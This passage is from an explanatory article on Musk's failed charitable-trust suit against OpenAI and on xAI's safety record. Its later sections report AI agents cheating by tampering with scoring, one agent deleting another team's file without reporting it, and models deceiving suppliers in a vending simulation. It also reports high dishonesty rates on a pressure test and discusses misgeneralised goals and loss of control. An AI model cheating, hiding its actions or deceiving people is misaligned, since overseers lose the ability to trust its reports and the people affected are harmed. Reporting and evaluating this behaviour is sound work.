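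Under the limit on returns, investors could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in what was left. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. Gonzalez Rogers saw no evidence that Altman told Musk the details of the limit or of this transfer. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. In 2018, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered whether the big donors knew of OpenAI's commercial plans, because he could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could become "a closed, for profit thing".

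### Could Musk enforce the terms?

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court on 5 August 2024. A charity normally owns a gift outright, and a donor who later dislikes its decisions cannot sue. But some gifts create a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the property for a stated charitable purpose. Under California law, the donor must have shown an intention to create a trust, the trust must contain property, and its purpose must be charitable. For example, a gift to a hospital creates a trust if it is for medical research, but not if it is for the hospital's general purposes.

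OpenAI's lawyers put Musk's gifts in the first group. They argued that the terms he cited were OpenAI's public commitments, which apply to every donor's money. OpenAI's tax filings had reported no restricted gifts, and Musk had access to them but had not objected. Musk replied that he had given on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. On 15 January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the matter without a trial, because the evidence could support either side. She rejected the argument that a condition must go beyond what the charity already does. A gift to a research hospital for medical research, for example, can create a trust even though such research is part of the hospital's ordinary work.

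The parties also disputed who may enforce such a trust. California once left this to its attorney general, but in 1964 its Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust. In 2005 a state appeals court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, for failing to properly fill a professorship of heart and chest surgery. OpenAI's lawyers argued that this donor, unlike Musk, had kept a right to get the gift back if the terms were broken. Gonzalez Rogers replied that they had misread the case, because the money would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor. She also relied on a 2012 restatement of trust law, a reference work that courts often follow, which allows donors to sue.

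OpenAI next argued that Musk had never given it any cash. The cash had come from YC.org and the DAFs, which owned it, and Musk had given up control in exchange for a tax deduction. OpenAI's lawyers cited an earlier case in which Philip Pinkert had sued the charity that ran his DAF for charging excessive fees, and the court found that he had no right to sue.

Gonzalez Rogers found Musk's case different from Pinkert's. Pinkert had complained about fees, over which he had kept no right to advise. Musk had kept the right to advise which charity should receive his money, had used it to choose OpenAI, and was suing OpenAI for breaking the terms. She reasoned that many charitable trusts would become harder to enforce if donors lost their rights by paying through an intermediary. She therefore held that using a DAF did not by itself prevent Musk from suing. OpenAI's lawyers had noted that no court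 had let a DAF donor sue the charity that ultimately received the money before. Other courts do not have to follow her ruling, and the objection that Musk had traded control for a tax deduction has some merit.

### The verdict and the appeal

The trial began in late April 2026. Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman reached the jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at Musk's expense). Musk's damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's gifts, about 3,500 times what he had given, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

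The jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring the trust claim, so it was too late if he knew or should have known of the breach before 5 August 2021. (The limit for unjust enrichment was two years.) Musk said that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he discovered the full extent only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. In his favour, Altman had told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit". But Musk had received the terms of the for-profit arm in 2018, and in September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". That post is hard to reconcile with the claim that he learned of the problem in 2023.

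On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before the 2021 date (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). They deliberated for less than two hours. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to The Ringer (2026). Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust failed for the same reason.

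William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called the verdict "a substantive one" and said it showed that Musk's stories were not facts. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo replied that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Molo described the verdict more accurately. The jury made a finding of fact about what Musk knew and when, but it did not decide whether he had attached conditions to his gifts or whether OpenAI had broken them. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved unfairly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

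Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, PBS reported. Eight days later, his lawyers were preparing the appeal, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). Press reports up to late November 2026 mention neither a filed appeal nor a ruling on one. Part of the case was still open in May, including Musk's claims that OpenAI had competed unfairly. In federal court, a party can usually appeal only after the judge has dealt with every claim.

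Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, said in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* that parties can very rarely appeal this kind of decision, because the time limit is usually a clear rule. Musk's companies have a separate case against OpenAI about competition between chatbots, which goes to a jury in Texas in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). That case does not concern Musk's gifts to OpenAI.

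## Does founding xAI fit with Musk's warnings?

Musk incorporated an AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023. On 22 March FLI published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and Musk signed it. The press discovered xAI in April, so the letter's first readers did not know that Musk was preparing to compete with those laboratories. He launched the company publicly on 12 July, with about ten weeks of the proposed pause left. In November xAI began offering a chatbot, Grok, to users of X, the social network Musk owns.

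No laboratory paused. xAI did not break the letter's terms, because its first model was weaker than GPT-4. But a pause would have done Musk little harm, and it would have held OpenAI back while he hired staff and bought hardware.

xAI started as a benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a positive effect on society as well as to profit. Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI gave up this status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports from state records that CNBC had found. Musk was then already suing OpenAI, in an earlier case that he later dropped, for abandoning its own public mission. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

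At the trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk whether it was a safety risk for an AI company to operate for profit. Musk said it "creates some safety risk". Savitt asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, and Musk said yes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Musk added that he had never opposed for-profit AI companies, only turning a nonprofit into one. That is a coherent position on charity law, but not a safety reason to prefer xAI to OpenAI.

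### Musk's case for taking part

Musk said in July 2023 that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. According to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he told Walter Isaacson in October 2026 that no individual could stop a worldwide race, so he could either watch or take part. By taking part, he said, he might be able to correct at least one of the leading models. If AGI is coming anyway, one more developer adds little danger, and a developer who fears the technology may handle it better than one who does not.

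Musk could also have paid other people to work on safety, as he did in 2015. Any laboratory could make his argument, and OpenAI's founders had made a similar one about Google. A new company worsens the race that Musk described to state governors in 2017 unless it is noticeably more careful than the companies already in it.

His second reason is that a rival limits the power of Google and OpenAI. He had made the same argument for OpenAI in 2015, when Google was far ahead of everyone. The argument was weaker by 2023, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were already competing. xAI added another owner, but one who also controlled rockets, a satellite network and a large social network. Brockman and Sutskever's 2017 objection to Musk controlling OpenAI applies to xAI as well.

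The third reason is that Musk wanted xAI's systems to be "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to keep people around, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He thought this was safer than programming morality into a machine, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that a system taught to be good would learn how to be the opposite.

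Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's openness in 2015, responded within a week in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He liked the idea of a curious AI and shared the worry about imposing one group's values, but had two objections.

The first objection was that a curious superintelligence would not be safe. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their experiments usually harm or kill the flies. An AI could find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It could also learn what it wanted to know from a few thousand people and simulate the rest. Even if it enjoyed watching people flourish, it might eventually learn enough and lose interest.

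His second objection was that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious and penalise behaviour that does not, but several different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose the system learns to maximise its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is. It would still explore jungles and send probes to distant moons, so it would pass every test. Once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could be completely certain about the contents of an empty one.

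Scott Alexander preferred an AI that follows orders to one whose basic goal is curiosity. Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious and tell it to stop if it began to harm people, but if he made curiosity its basic goal, he could not reverse that choice later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, agree with the first objection. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book, they write that happy, free humans "are not a particularly efficient use of resources" for producing truths.

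In later interviews, Musk answered only part of this criticism. He told Isaacson that training a model to accept two contradictory statements could drive it mad. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which must deliver its crew to their destination while hiding the mission's purpose from them. It concludes that it can do both if the crew are dead. This is a decent argument for training models to be honest, but an honest system could still be indifferent to people.

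In December 2026 Musk suggested another goal, maximising the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, according to 虎嗅网, which also translated that interview. This goal mentions people, so it partly meets the first objection. But it is also a moral value that somebody chose, which Musk had wanted to avoid in 2023, and it does not address the second objection. Musk made that objection more serious when he told Isaacson that people could not realistically keep control of a far more intelligent machine. If they cannot correct it later, they have to get its goals right the first time.

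### What he has said about the risk since 2023

Musk has continued to say that AI could end in disaster. In October 2024, while raising billions of dollars for xAI, he told an investment conference in Riyadh that there was a "10% to 20%" chance that it "goes bad", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports. In September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz recalled Musk giving him the same range for the chance that AI would destroy humanity, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). That month Musk told China Media Group that the chance of a bad outcome was about 10%, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026).

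Musk gave no figure in an interview with the magazine Tablet on 1 December 2026. 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) reports that he said only that the chance of a superintelligence getting out of control and destroying all or nearly all of humanity was not zero. These estimates do not all refer to the same event, and Musk has not explained how he reached them, so the lower numbers are poor evidence that he has become less worried.

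His views on what to do about the danger have changed much more. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Musk called the decision tough but thought California should probably pass the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

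By July 2026 Musk had doubts about stopping AI. Il Foglio (2026) reports that he told The Economist that even if a button could stop it, perhaps nobody should press it, because the most likely outcome was extraordinary abundance. When asked about the dangers of AI at a technology conference in September 2026, he joked that everyone was going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*.

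He still wanted some checks. In the Economist interview, he proposed that the leading companies talk about safety every few weeks and review each other's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort, according to Fortune (2026). Rival companies have the expertise to find faults in a model and a good reason to look for them. But unlike the regulator Musk wanted in 2017, they have no power to stop a release, and they may exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor.

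### How xAI has behaved

When xAI launched, it took on Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. xAI's safety record since then has been poor, though it improved somewhat in 2026.

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler" (Fortune, 2025). xAI apologised, blamed an update that for about 16 hours had led Grok to imitate users' extremist posts, and removed the instructions responsible. Its competitor OpenAI had already learned to prevent this failure by 2023, when Scott Alexander used ChatGPT's refusal to say anything good about Hitler as an example of training that works.

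xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, a day later. Its main safety document, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the public could start using the model. The document covers Grok's willingness to help with weapons, and tendencies such as deception and seeking power, which are the dangers Musk had warned about. Publishing it after the release meant that outsiders could not check the results beforehand.

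In the same month xAI published a risk management framework. One of its limits was that a model should lie in less than half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether an AI under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI set this limit aside a week later, when it announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that it did not expect people to use it as a general assistant. Lower capability does reduce the danger, but a coding agent acts on a computer, often with little supervision, so its dishonesty still matters.

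Around the turn of 2026, users of X used Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission each opened an investigation. xAI first restricted the image tool on X to paying customers and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Such images don't threaten human existence, but xAI acted only after the harm and the outcry, and Musk had told the governors that waiting that long would be too late with AI.

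xAI's position on regulation is mixed. In July 2025 it agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI companies but objected to other parts. In December it sued California over a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. That same week it issued a new risk framework, xAI (2025), which it said complied with California's law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. So the company has accepted some rules about extreme dangers while fighting others, which fits Musk's support for SB 1047 fairly well.

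Its testing has also improved. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to test, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and reported that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even when users tried to trick it (*Grok 4.20 Model Card*, 2026). According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), the biotechnology company LatchBio found in September that Grok 4.6 was the best of the models it tested at refusing disguised requests for dangerous biology while still doing routine work.

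### How outsiders rate it

The Future of Life Institute, whose first grants Musk paid for, now grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave xAI an F (0.65 on a scale that runs to 4.3). Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

FLI's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and FLI averaged the grades. One was Stuart Russell, whose research Musk's money had supported in 2015. The index found no evidence that xAI had "a meaningful safety team". It also found that nothing in xAI's procedures connected a breach of its own risk limits, such as the one by Grok Code Fast 1, to a decision about release.

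xAI had been fourth, with a D and 1.17, in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). It fell to seventh. The change in rank makes the decline look larger than it was, because the companies from fourth to eighth place had been very close together, but xAI's score still dropped by almost half.

The index has weaknesses. It relies mainly on public information, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered FLI's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which FLI favours. In 2026, xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time. But these indicators cannot explain most of the gap, because xAI also failed on current harms, governance and existential safety. Five other companies also failed on existential safety, where no company scored above a D+.

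Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests the models directly rather than relying on what companies disclose. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

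This is a more advanced version of the fault in OpenAI's boat race. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of its runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Rates among the 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The result shows that xAI released a model with this fault when others had largely fixed it. One bad result does not prove that a whole company is careless, though, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of its runs.

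The results are less one-sided on deception. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which models run a vending-machine business for a year. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from its suppliers, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models deceived their suppliers too.

### Sincere, changed or competitive?

Musk presents founding xAI as consistent with his warnings. He told Isaacson that he had never denied the danger, and that joining in was the best way left to reduce it. His argument holds only if xAI is safer than its competitors, and most of the 2026 evidence suggests it is less safe than OpenAI and Google, the two companies it was supposed to counterbalance.

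Il Foglio reads the Economist interview as showing that Musk still fears AI but no longer sees any realistic way to stop it. That fits his words well, especially his change from wanting a pause in 2023 to doubting in 2026 whether anyone should use a stop button. It fits the dates less well, because he registered xAI before he signed the letter calling for a pause, rather than after that call had failed.

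The least charitable view comes from OpenAI and Altman, who say that Musk's lawsuit is really meant to weaken a competitor of xAI. The same suspicion applies to the pause letter. OpenAI and Altman have an obvious interest in saying this, because they compete with Musk and were defendants in the case. Musk's warnings also began nine years before xAI existed. The best evidence against their view is that Musk supported SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI too, when OpenAI did not.

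His donations help to decide between these views. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more could fund independent safety research regardless of what his own company was doing, and the $10 million Musk pledged in 2015 would be a small sum for him today. Yet his only known gift to outside AI safety work after 2020 is the $4 million the Musk Foundation gave FLI in 2021. He may have given more anonymously through a donor-advised fund. If he did not, he stopped funding independent safety research before he started xAI, and xAI has not made up for the lost funding.

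Musk probably believes that AI is dangerous, since he warned about it long before doing so could help his business, and he backed a bill that would have restricted his own company. But this belief seems to have had little influence on how he runs xAI. When safety would have meant delaying a model or keeping to a limit, as with Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1, the company released the model anyway.
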